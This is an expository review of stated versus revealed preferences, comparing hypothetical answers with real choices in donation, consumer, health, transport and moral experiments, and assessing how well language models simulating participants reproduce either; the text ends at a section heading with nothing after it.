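# Stated and Revealed Preferences in Language Models That Simulate Human Participants

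## Stated answers, real choices and simulated participants

A stated preference is what a person says they would choose, pay or do when the answer has no consequences for them. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice whose consequences the person bears. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study consumers through what they buy. Social scientists now collect both kinds of evidence, and the two often conflict.

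Since the early 2020s, researchers have also used language models (programs that have learned from a very large body of writing how to continue a text) as simulated participants. They describe a person and an experiment to the model, have it answer in that person's place, and check its answers against those of human participants. The method is cheap and fast, and it might also give the builders of AI systems an estimate of what people want. The quality of that estimate depends on what the simulated answers imitate.

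### One donation, four quantities

In 2006, uniformed solicitors at Poás National Park in Costa Rica approached 991 foreign tourists who had just seen the volcano's crater. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2008) report the experiment in *Does Context Matter More for Hypothetical Than for Actual Contributions?* The solicitors asked about half of the tourists to donate to the park, and these tourists could put money in an envelope. The others heard almost the same script but were asked how much they would give if they could donate. In the group asked for real donations, 48% gave something, and the average over everyone asked was $2.43. In the hypothetical group, 87% said they would give, and the average was $7.58.

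The money in the envelope is the real choice, R. The amount a tourist named is the stated answer, S. Economists call the difference between them hypothetical bias. Both reflect W, what the tourist wants, which is how much the park's upkeep matters to her compared with everything else she could do with the money. If a researcher gives a language model a description of the tourist and the solicitor's script, the amount the model produces is the simulated answer, M. If M were $8, it would imitate S well but forecast R poorly.

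Different tourists answered the two requests, so the experiment compares R and S only as group averages. It doesn't show how much a particular visitor who named $10 would have put in the envelope.

*How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives reasons not to treat R as the truth about W, even though money is harder to fake than words. It defines revealed preferences as the tastes that rationalise a person's observed actions, and normative preferences as those that represent the person's actual interests. Five things make a disparity between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. A tourist who gives $5 to a park she will never see again has at least limited experience of the decision. She may also give because someone in uniform is watching,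 although this hardly mattered at Poás, where the average donation was $2.48 when the solicitor counted the money and $2.37 when the donor sealed it in private.

There may be no fixed W to measure. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, a study of how people choose between bundles of goods, notes an unsettled debate over whether people already have preferences before they choose or construct them at the moment of choice. Either way, W is unobservable, and R and S are two kinds of evidence about it.

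### Vignettes, payments and treatment effects

Much of the evidence on human judgement consists of stated answers. Researchers often collect them with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of imagined situations followed by questions. In *Do Contexts Matter for Willingness to Donate to Natural Disaster Relief*, Andorfer and Otte (2013) systematically varied the features of hypothetical disasters and asked respondents how much money they would most likely donate, without collecting any donations.

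An incentivised experiment pays participants according to their choices. In the dictator game, for instance, one participant receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another, and both keep their shares. If the experimenter announces that the sum is imaginary, the same game yields a stated answer (S). In practice, the distinction between stated answers and real choices can be unclear. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* describes online games with real, probabilistic and hypothetical payment. In a separate study of 299 people, many of those who read standard instructions for hypothetical payment still expected real money. Their decisions were stated answers from the experimenter's point of view, but closer to real choices from their own.

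Experimenters usually care less about the level of an answer than about what changes it. A treatment effect is the difference in average outcome that an experimental condition causes. At Poás, the solicitors told some tourists that one of the most common donations had been $2, and told others $5 or $10. Comparing these groups gives one treatment effect for the real request and another for the imagined one.

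| | Real request (R) | Imagined request (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Average after hearing "$2" | $1.92 | $5.28 |
| Average after hearing "$10" | $2.78 | $9.07 |
| Difference | $0.86 | $3.79 |
| Average among givers only, "$2" | $3.46 | $6.00 |
| Average among givers only, "$10" | $5.92 | $10.22 |

The suggestion changed stated gifts by more than four times as many dollars as real ones. Among givers only, the proportional change was nearly identical, at about 70% in each column. Alpizar and colleagues tested whether the suggested amounts and the presence of an observer affected real and imagined gifts differently, and found no significant difference apart from one weak result in one of their statistical models. A simulation that reproduced the 70% change would therefore fit both columns, and we would need the dollar amounts to tell whether the model had imitated what tourists say or what they do.

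### How researchers run a simulation

To get M for the park, a researcher would begin with a persona, a description of the person to imitate. An example in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes a conservative 42-year-old Black woman who lives in a metropolitan area on an income of $150,000 to $175,000. A persona can contain much less detail. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used only a title and a surname, and the title alone changed the results. Researchers can also use much more detail by building a digital twin, a simulated participant based on one real person's earlier answers or interview.

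The scenario follows the persona, ideally in the words the human participants read. The treatment is a difference in wording, so the park experiment would need two texts that are identical except that one mentions $2 and the other $10. The researcher then adds the question and the permitted answers. For example, the model playing the conservative 42-year-old is given a headline about young Americans without savings and asked to rate her worry about the economy from 1 to 7. The prompt also includes a general instruction. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) uses one that first tells the model it is a survey participant, then directs it to complete the survey as this specific person would, in a fixed format and with no extra text.

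Models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a researcher can adjust a prompt until it produces the result they want. Aher and colleagues guarded against this by tuning their prompts only to increase the share of usable answers, before looking at the outcomes.

A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and one answer per persona is not enough. Researchers therefore repeat the prompt, usually across many personas. When only a few answers are possible, they can instead read the probability that the model assigns to each one, which equals the share it would get if the prompt were repeated indefinitely.

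The rest is arithmetic. The researcher averages the answers in each condition and subtracts. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, write the human treatment effect and the simulated one side by side:

τ_H = E[Y(1, H) − Y(0, H)]

τ_L = E[Y(1, L) − Y(0, L)]

The treatment effect is the sample's average answer with the treatment minus its average answer without it, written τ_H for human participants and τ_L for the language model. Researchers then ask whether τ_L has the same sign as τ_H, whether both are statistically significant, and sometimes whether they are similar in size. Zhu and colleagues point out that τ_L can be wrong for two reasons. The personas may be a poor sample of the population, or the treatment may affect the model differently from people even when the personas are right.

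The formula has no term for whether the human answers in Y were S or R. If the human study was a vignette survey, a perfect simulation's τ_L equals the effect on what people said. The simulation then succeeds on the study's own terms, but it doesn't show what people would have done.

### What becomes of the money

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a black box that takes in one string of text and puts out another. If the original experiment paid its human participants, the model therefore receives only a description of the payment.

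The Ultimatum Game illustrates the change. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. People often reject low offers, even though they lose money by doing so. In the version that Aher and colleagues gave to a series of OpenAI models, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text stops where Ms. Huang decides. No one gains or loses money, whichever word the model produces next.

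The same study includes a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch, some of them under extreme stress. In the simulation, 75 of 100 simulated participants reached it, but they were responding to a transcript with a line about someone pounding on a wall.

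A model's simulated choices might resemble people's real choices and not only their stated answers, even though nothing is at stake for the model, because its training text includes accounts of what people did as well as what they said they would do. In Aher and colleagues' simulation of the Ultimatum Game, the largest model, text-davinci-002, almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted offers of $1 or less, close to the pattern in human studies. But Aher and colleagues acknowledge that the training data almost certainly included descriptions of the famous experiments they simulated. They wrote new variants of the other experiments, including a new obedience scenario, but not of the Ultimatum Game, so the model may have matched the human pattern by reproducing published results.

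The wording of the request also matters. Telling a model to fill in a survey as a particular person steers it towards S. A researcher can instead ask the model to forecast behaviour. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) does this by comparing GPT-4's estimates of average giving in dictator games with the actual averages. In one British experiment, people gave 0.297 of the money on average, and GPT-4 estimated 0.400. When the rules also allowed the dictator to take money from the other player, the human average fell to −0.176, meaning that people took money on balance. GPT-4's estimate fell to 0.171. It predicted the direction of the change but only about half its size, and it wrongly predicted that people would still give on balance.

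### What a model predicts and what it prefers

All of this concerns what a model predicts about people. Researchers have borrowed the same terms, with a different meaning, for separate work on what the model itself prefers.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4.1. They asked each model a general question, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and called the answer its stated preference. Then they gave the model a specific scenario and called its choice there its revealed preference. In one scenario, the model controls a self-driving car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person, or two in a variant. Small changes in the scenario often shifted the model's answer away from the general principle.

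But the car is imaginary, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the "revealed" condition was a hypothetical case, not a choice the model could plausibly think it was facing. In human terms, both conditions yield S, one with more detail than the other. Another item from Gu and colleagues also makes it unclear whose preference is being measured. The general question is whether *people* put looks above money when they choose partners, while the specific one begins by telling the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year. This compares a belief about humans with the behavior of a simulated human, and it is hard to see the model's own preference in either.

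The broad usage is common. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, count abstract comparisons between 16 values as stated preferences and choices in written dilemmas as revealed ones. Across 24 models, they found that the agreement between the two depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When models could reply "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, the rank correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also do so in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Part of the reported gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore comes from the answer options. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use a model's diagnoses in written clinical cases to infer how it weighs a missed illness against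 a false alarm. They call these weights revealed preferences, though no patient's care depended on the diagnoses. They found that the models described their own weights poorly.

Researchers can give a model's choice a consequence. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. One finding was that models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. It is still unclear whether doing a task burdens a model the way paying $5 burdens a tourist.

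From here on, "revealed preference" keeps its narrow sense of a preference inferred from a choice whose consequences the chooser bears. A choice in a written scenario is a stated preference, however detailed the scenario and whether a person or a model makes the choice. The preferences of the models themselves are a separate subject. M matters here for how it compares with R and S. When people do as they say, M can match both, so the informative cases are those where the two differ, as in Poás, where 87% said they would give and 48% gave. Such cases can show which of the two the model reproduces.

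## How people's hypothetical answers compare with their real choices

Tourists at Poás who were asked hypothetically how much they would give named sums about three times as large as other tourists there actually gave. Economists have made comparisons like this since the 1970s, mostly to learn whether surveys can be used to put a price on things that nobody sells. Psychologists have made similar comparisons for moral choices. The two fields have found large gaps, small gaps and no detectable gap, and some gaps ran in the opposite direction from the one expected.

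### Stated and actual payments

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. The factor depended partly on whether the good was private, like a box of strawberries, or public, like a park that everyone can enjoy whether or not they pay. It also depended on whether researchers asked for willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for the good, or for the least they would accept instead of it.

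Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used stricter inclusion criteria. They kept only studies of willingness to pay that used the same method for the real and hypothetical questions, which left 28 studies and 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to real payment was 2.60, but the median was 1.35, because a few studies had very large ratios (the largest was 25). They also showed that one of List and Gallet's results, the difference in bias between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, depended on two extreme values from a single study, which had used an auction for the real question and an open-ended question for the hypothetical one. Their checks of List and Gallet's data still showed a smaller bias for private goods.

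*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020), the most recent of the three analyses, reports a much lower figure. Across 115 comparisons from 77 studies, stated prices exceeded real ones by 21% on average. In 16 of the comparisons, people understated what they would pay.

Much of the gap between a factor of 3 and an excess of 21% comes from what the researchers counted and how they averaged it. Schmidt and Bijmolt left out public goods and dropped two comparisons with ratios of roughly eight and nine. They also averaged the logarithm of each ratio, so that halving counts as much as doubling. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.3 and 8 have an ordinary mean of 3.5, while the logarithmic method gives 2.3. For a typical private good, an overstatement of a fifth to a third is a better guess than a tripling. The ratio for Poás, a public good, is well above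 that range at 3.1.

Murphy and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the average real payment, R, from the average stated payment, S, in dollars:

ln R = 0.199 + 0.498 ln S + 0.046 (ln S)²

When people say they would pay $7.18, the equation predicts that they actually pay $3.89. When they say $26.55, it predicts $10.24, so the ratio of stated to actual payment rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Noise alone would produce some of this pattern, since a stated average that is too high by chance also yields a high ratio.

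The analyses differ on which survey methods reduce bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents chose among set answers than when they named a price themselves. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a price from choices among whole products, raised the ratio by about 11%. Part of this conflict arises because Murphy and colleagues classify a plain yes-or-no question about a price as a choice method, while Schmidt and Bijmolt classify it as a direct question. The two teams also disagree about studies that ask the same people both the hypothetical and the real question. Murphy and colleagues associate that design with less bias, and Schmidt and Bijmolt with about 9% more. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results depend on the statistical model and that there is no theory for choosing the right one.

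### Agreement in level, ranking and treatment effect

Hypothetical answers can misstate amounts and still show correctly how people rank options or how a treatment changes their choices. A charity planning its budget needs to know how many people will give and how much. A park authority deciding which of two trails to repair may need only the ranking, while an experimenter wants the treatment effect.

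Hypothetical bias damages these three things unequally. Call the average bias b₀ without the treatment and b₁ with it. The effect on stated answers, τ_S, then equals the effect on real choices, τ_R, plus the change in the bias:

τ_S = τ_R + (b₁ − b₀)

A constant bias, however large, cancels out when two groups are compared. At Poás the bias varied with the amount mentioned. Tourists who heard "$2" overstated what they would give by $3.36 on average, and those who heard "$10" overstated it by $6.29. That difference of $2.93 is the whole gap between the stated effect of $3.79 and the real effect of $0.86. If a bias multiplies every amount by the same factor, the effect is too large in dollars but correct as a percentage. This is roughly what happened among the tourists who gave something.

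Hypothetical choices can understate the effect of one kind of information and overstate the effect of another. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment by Aoki and others on food additives. Information about taste changed choices more when people had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks changed choices more when the purchase was imaginary. A food company that tested both messages in a survey could easily pick the wrong one. The bias can also vary between groups of people. In a study by Brown and Taylor, also covered in the review, men's overstatement for a public good was three times as large as women's, so a survey would have misjudged the difference between the sexes even if it had ranked the goods correctly.

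The evidence is more favourable for rankings across goods. Murphy and colleagues cite a comparison by Carson and others that found a correlation of 0.89 between hypothetical and market behaviour. But a correlation doesn't show whether the amounts match, since it would be 1 even if every hypothetical value were exactly twice the market value. Murphy and colleagues also caution that Carson's team estimated its market values from behaviour such as spending on travel to reach a site, and that these estimates contain a good deal of unexplained variation. The comparison therefore shows that two imperfect measures are correlated. It doesn't test criterion validity, which requires a benchmark closer to the truth, such as actual payments for the same good.

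### Choice experiments in four fields

In a choice experiment, respondents pick repeatedly from small sets of options that differ in several features, usually including price. An analyst then works out how much each feature matters. For two options A and B, a common model is

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V_A − V_B)))

V is the value of an option, which rises with quality and falls with price. The scale, λ, measures how consistently choices follow those values. If option A's value is one unit higher than option B's, people choose A 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 88% of the time when λ is 2. The extra amount a person would pay for better quality depends on the weight of quality divided by the weight of price, where λ cancels out. Two sets of choices can therefore imply the same trade-off between quality and price but different market shares.

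Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. The four fields they covered came close to consensus on only one finding, that the two kinds of choices differ in scale. In many of the studies, hypothetical choices also matched realistic ones on trade-offs but not on totals. In Lusk and Schroeder's experiment with ribeye steak, hypothetical choices greatly overestimated how often people would buy any steak, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. An experiment with salmon had the same result. When Ready and others asked for donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people agreed to donate when the donation was hypothetical as when it was real. People seem to exaggerate their willingness to spend money more than they misreport what they would spend it on.

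Findings vary by field. Of 18 consumer studies, mostly about food and drink, 11 found strong evidence of bias. The 15 environmental studies had mixed results. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no evidence of bias, even though nine of the ten used a demanding benchmark. They compared hypothetical answers with the real decisions of patients, doctors or health authorities, such as whether to have a vaccination or screening test, or which drug to prescribe. Bias may really be lower in health, perhaps because people have thought about their treatment before a researcher asks. But all ten health studies compared answers and choices from the same individuals, and people like to appear consistent, so this design could explain part of the difference from consumer studies. The health surveys were better at identifying people who would accept a treatment than people who would decline it.

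Hypothetical answers seem least reliable in transport, where 12 of 14 studies found significant bias, often in the opposite direction from Poás. Drivers on a congested American road paid more to save time than surveys had implied. Krčál and others ran a laboratory experiment in two versions that differed only in whether participants really had to wait and really received the money. The value of avoiding the wait in the hypothetical version was 70% of the value in the real one. The two studies that found no significant bias were both about pedestrians' evacuation routes, and neither involved money.

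Predictions from a survey can also become less accurate over time. Araña and León predicted market shares from a choice experiment on corporate social responsibility. Their forecasts were very accurate at first, but the hypothetical data could not reproduce later changes in the market.

### Choices about delay and risk

Psychologists measure impatience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and attitudes to risk by asking them to choose between a certain reward and a larger, uncertain one. In the experiments that Haghani and colleagues collect, people have usually chosen similarly whether the rewards were real or hypothetical. Bickel and others gave the same people both real and hypothetical choices inside a brain scanner, and paid out one of the real choices at random. They found no significant difference in how steeply people discounted delayed money,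 or in activity in the brain regions they examined. Other researchers found the same for money in other samples, and for delayed or uncertain bites of food.

Cigarettes were an exception. Green and Lawyer found that smokers discounted potentially real cigarettes more steeply than imaginary ones, for both delay and risk, but made the same choices about money in both conditions. This may be because a craving is harder to imagine than a sum of money.

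Monetary choices of this kind should be easy to answer truthfully. Both options are gains, so participants never have to give up anything they already have, and neither answer is more flattering. Still, failing to find a difference between two sets of answers is weaker evidence than showing that they match, and brain-imaging experiments tend to have few participants.

### Money against another person's pain

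The gap between hypothetical and real choices is widest for moral decisions. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each participant £20 and introduced them to a stranger who was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 to weaken each shock, and spending the full £1 stopped it. A random multiplier could increase the money they kept to as much as £200. After each decision, they watched the stranger's hand over a video link. The stranger was working with the experimenters, and the video was a recording of real shocks given earlier.

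The 20 people who made this decision for real kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Only 7% of them said they would keep any money at the stranger's expense. The researchers had also described the experiment to 88 other people, and 74% of them predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

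The two groups differed in more than whether the stakes were real. The group with real money made 20 graded decisions after meeting the stranger and feeling a sample shock, while the hypothetical group answered a single question about spending the £20 or keeping it. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore ran three more hypothetical versions. In the simplest, 63 people read a longer description. In the next, 18 people made all 20 decisions on a computer. In the most detailed, 15 people also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but they had no real money and knew that no one would be hurt. Participants kept more in each successive version, and those in the most detailed one kept about as much as the people with real money.

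So the lack of detail mattered at least as much here as the lack of stakes. The result rests on a comparison of 15 people with 20, which could miss a moderate difference. It still suggests that hypothetical scenarios vary in how closely people's answers match their behaviour, and that answers to a typical vignette of a few sentences match it least. A researcher would usually paste those same few sentences into a language model's prompt.

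### Trolley problems with real victims

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. The student was told that the five mice would get a very painful shock after 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

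Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the shock go to the five, while 34% of the 83 who read about the same situation said they would. Most people in both groups chose to redirect the shock, so a survey would have identified the majority choice but underestimated how many people made it.

The students had also judged ten written trolley-type dilemmas, which allows a stricter test of whether a person's answers predict that same person's choice. Students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button for the imaginary mice (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no relation). When the mice were real, the odds ratio was 1.35, which the researchers could not distinguish from no relation. The written answers did predict how much students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

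Critics soon pointed out that one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two differ. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded the point in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* and noted that their study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference of this kind. Another weakness was that many students in the "real" condition only partly believed the choice was real. On average, students reported having been 55% sure that no shock would come, though leaving out the most sceptical didn't change the results.

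Written dilemmas fared better in later studies with human victims. In *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), which Roets also worked on, 438 people faced a choice about minor but real physical harm. The expanded version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports two studies with 794 people. Participants could let two people receive painful shocks or shock a third person instead. Their answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. When they faced the choice a second time, about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the harm fairly. Written dilemmas usually have no second round, so they leave out this concern for fairness.

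These experiments differ on whether people behave worse than they say they would. In FeldmanHall's experiment, participants making the real choice were more selfish than those who read the vignette. The students with the mice were more willing than those answering hypothetically to harm one animal for the sake of five, which many moral philosophers would call better. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Teper and others in which people cheated less on a mathematics task than they had predicted.

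### Why answers and choices differ

*Explaining the Discrepancy between Intentions and Actions* (2004) reports a study in which 160 students voted in hypothetical and real referendums on contributing $8 to a scholarship fund. Students overstated their willingness to contribute in the hypothetical vote, and lukewarm supporters switching to no when faced with a real price could not account for this. Researchers have proposed several other causes, but none explains all the evidence.

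The simplest explanation is that people have no budget limit when the money is imaginary, so someone can promise $500 in a survey without having to find it. If this were the main cause, the bias should grow quickly with price, because almost anyone can afford a small sum. Schmidt and Bijmolt found only weak support for this. Each extra dollar of product value raised the ratio of stated to real price by 0.02%, so a product worth $500 more would have a ratio about 10% higher, and the estimate missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A missing budget also can't explain why drivers *understate* what they would pay to avoid traffic.

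People may also overstate what they would give because they want to look good. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, whose work Haghani and colleagues review, compared contributions to a wildlife campaign with the choice of a voucher. They found significant hypothetical bias for the wildlife campaign and none for the voucher. Taylor and others likewise found overstatement for planting trees in public places but not for a private good. People also like to think well of themselves, even when no one is watching. That would fit with Poás, where it made little difference whether the solicitor could see the donation. The real payment may therefore be inflated too. If someone puts $5 in an envelope partly to feel good about herself, the $5 doesn't measure only how much she cares about the park.

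Missing detail and emotion could explain more of the differences than the other proposed causes, because they can push answers in either direction. Calm people tend to misjudge how they will choose when they are hungry, frightened or late, which psychologists call the "hot-cold empathy gap". Kang and Camerer found that people would pay more to avoid eating something unpleasant when they would really have had to eat it than when the choice was hypothetical. People may likewise find a traffic jam easier to tolerate in a questionnaire than on the road. Brain imaging fits this account. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), real decisions produced activity in the amygdala and anterior cingulate, which are involved in social and emotional processing, while activity during hypothetical decisions resembled that seen when people imagine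 things. But brain activity during a choice doesn't prove that emotion changed the choice. Bostyn and colleagues also point out that, according to a leading theory, emotion makes people refuse to harm one to save several. More people should therefore have refused when the mice were real, but fewer did.

Another possible explanation is that respondents have no reason to think hard. Weighing several features against a price is tiring, so people may agree with the question or pick whichever option saves them the effort. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Kang and others timed people deciding whether to buy ordinary products such as watches and backpacks. For items worth more to the participants than they cost, people decided faster when the purchase was real. If people rushed through imaginary purchases, one would expect the opposite, although slow answers aren't always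 careful ones. Luchini and Watson set up choices in which one answer earned participants the most money. People often failed to find it, and paying them according to their answers didn't make those answers more reliable.

Finally, respondents may not believe that their answers matter. Economists use the term *consequentiality* for the belief that an answer may affect what happens, either by making the respondent pay or by influencing a policy. A respondent who believes neither has no practical reason to tell the truth. But believing that her answer matters can also give her a reason to lie. She gains by understating what she would pay if she thinks a company will use the survey to set a price, or by exaggerating how much she wants a new park if she thinks others will pay for it. Meginnis and others found such deliberate misstatement in an experiment where they assigned the values themselves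 and so knew which answers were true.

### Remedies

A cheap-talk script is a passage before the question that warns respondents that people tend to exaggerate in surveys and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. In certainty correction, the researcher asks respondents after the question how sure they are and counts a yes only if the respondent is confident, or adjusts the estimate in a similar way. *EXTERNAL VALIDITY OF CONTINGENT VALUATION* cites earlier work showing that certainty correction reduces the excess of hypothetical yes answers over actual ones.

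Murphy and colleagues tested such techniques as a group, including budget reminders. In one of their statistical models, real payments were about 34% higher for a given stated amount when researchers had used a correction, so the stated and real amounts were closer. Another model was identical except that it recorded whether people answered in a group instead of whether they were students. There, the difference fell to 13% and was no longer statistically significant. The techniques probably help, but it is hard to say how much. Individual studies can be more encouraging. Fifer and others compared motorists' survey answers with satellite tracking of their cars and found that both cheap talk and certainty correction reduced the bias.

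Most of these techniques assume that people overstate. Where people understate, lowering their answers increases the error. Hultkrantz and Savsin tested a different method in the laboratory, tying the hypothetical choice to a real experience, and it reduced the stated value of saving time. If surveys already underestimate that value, as many transport studies have found, this method also increases the error.

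A researcher can also make the question consequential, so that the answers could affect a real decision. Vossler and others combined game theory with field experiments and concluded that people answer truthfully about public goods when they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This approach is more useful for a government survey about a real proposal than for a psychology study with a plainly invented scenario, where it would be false to tell participants that their answers have real consequences.

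The strongest way to reduce hypothetical bias is to carry out one of the respondent's choices, drawn at random, so that any of them might count. Wlömert and Eggers used this method for a new music-streaming service, and it predicted what the same people did five months after the launch better than purely hypothetical choices did. But researchers can use it only with something that exists and can be handed over. It also replaces the hypothetical question with a real choice, so it doesn't correct the bias in hypothetical answers.

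Adding detail is often more practical than using real payments. FeldmanHall's most detailed hypothetical version came close to real behaviour without any payment, and Yue and Tong found that showing people actual food products instead of pictures largely reduced the bias. Researchers can't safely divide every stated amount by a standard number. Murphy and colleagues mention an official American rule of thumb that halves stated amounts, which would have left the Poás estimate too high and put most consumer prices far too low.

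### Where statements track choices

The table grades each domain by how well unaided answers match behaviour, before any remedy.

| Domain | Match | What agrees | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | Mostly good | Seven of ten studies in the review by Haghani and colleagues found little or no bias | Surveys predict acceptance better than refusal |
| Money now or later, certain or risky | Mostly good | Usually the rate of discounting | Smokers discount real cigarettes more steeply |
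| Consumer goods | Partial | Often the trade-offs between features | Prices about 21% too high on average, according to Schmidt and Bijmolt; too many people say they would buy |
| Public goods and donations | Partial to poor | At Poás, the percentage effect of a suggested amount among givers | Amounts and the share of people giving, often by a wide margin |
| Sacrificing one to spare several | Partial | The majority choice, and to some degree who makes it | With the mice, 34% declined to intervene in the written version and 16% in the real one |
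| Travel time and tolls | Poor | Pedestrian routes in evacuations | Twelve of 14 studies found bias, often understatement |
| Own gain against another's pain | Poor for short vignettes | Answers after a full rehearsal of the situation | FeldmanHall and colleagues found £1.53 kept in the vignette and £12.52 in reality |

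## Scenario experiments repeated with language models

Repeating a published experiment with a language model can show whether the model predicts what people do (R) only if the original experiment recorded what people did. Most experiments in the large collections instead recorded people's answers after they read a text. The earliest of the well-known collections is a partial exception.

### Classic experiments as text

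Aher and colleagues simulated four experiments. Two of the original experiments, the Ultimatum Game and Milgram's obedience experiment, recorded participants' actions. In the simulated version of Milgram's experiment, a program wrote most of the record, including the voltage, the learner's silence and the experimenter's orders. The model wrote only what the participant did next. One simulated participant, Ms. Wagner, asked the experimenter for advice at 315 volts and then pushed a red stop button.

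These two simulations therefore used R as their benchmark, although the famous results were probably in the models' training data. The new obedience scenario avoids this problem, but it has no famous human result to check the model against.

The other two experiments recorded neither a stated preference nor a revealed one. In one, simulated participants judged whether sentences such as "The old man the boat" are grammatical (this one is, with "man" as the verb). In the other, they estimated obscure numerical facts. Most participants simulated by the newer models correctly answered that aluminium melts at 660 degrees centigrade, which few people know. Aher and colleagues call this unexpected failure a hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspect that it comes from the later training that makes models more truthful, because older models didn't show it.

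They also say experiments may be harder to simulate than surveys, because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. The larger collections that followed mostly left out experiments where this could happen.

### Ratings of other people's conduct

In the best-known early study, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with human ratings from earlier psychological studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. According to the online review *how are those ai participants doing anyway*, each prompt contained an instruction, four example scenarios and then the new one. The researchers drew the examples from 16 scenarios kept out of the test. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings.

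The human participants judged what somebody else did and didn't say what they would do themselves, so their ratings are one step further from behaviour than a hypothetical donation. A person can sincerely condemn yelling at servers and still do it. Imitating the ratings is appropriate if a researcher wants to know what people condemn, but the ratings are much weaker evidence of how people behave, as the students with the mice showed.

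A correlation of 0.95 is also easier to reach when the scenarios range from kind to cruel, since a model needs only to tell the two apart. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, set a harder test. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering only a few words, sometimes a single letter. New human participants and several models rated both versions. The table gives average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

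| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the lift on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand for information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

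In the first three rows, the model rated the new act almost exactly like the old one. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to similar strings of words and not to similar meanings. The fourth row fits that conclusion less well, because the model's rating moved slightly more than the human one. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and some of the rewordings are odd enough that people disagreed about them. A model might reasonably treat an "elderly mosquito" as a mistake. Still, the reason to run a simulation is to get answers on new items, and the test shows that a high correlation on familiar items doesn't guarantee that those answers will be good.

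The models' ratings also varied far too little. For the original lift scenario, the standard deviation (how widely answers spread around their average) was 1.78 for the human ratings and 0.19 for the model's. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) proposes asking the model directly how widely people's answers would vary and what proportion would choose each response. This recovered the range of human answers better than common prompting strategies did. The models' answers also matched people's more closely when human readers found the scenarios clear. Models could predict which scenarios people would find confusing, but they were poor at estimating their own errors.

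### Why the collections contain so little behaviour

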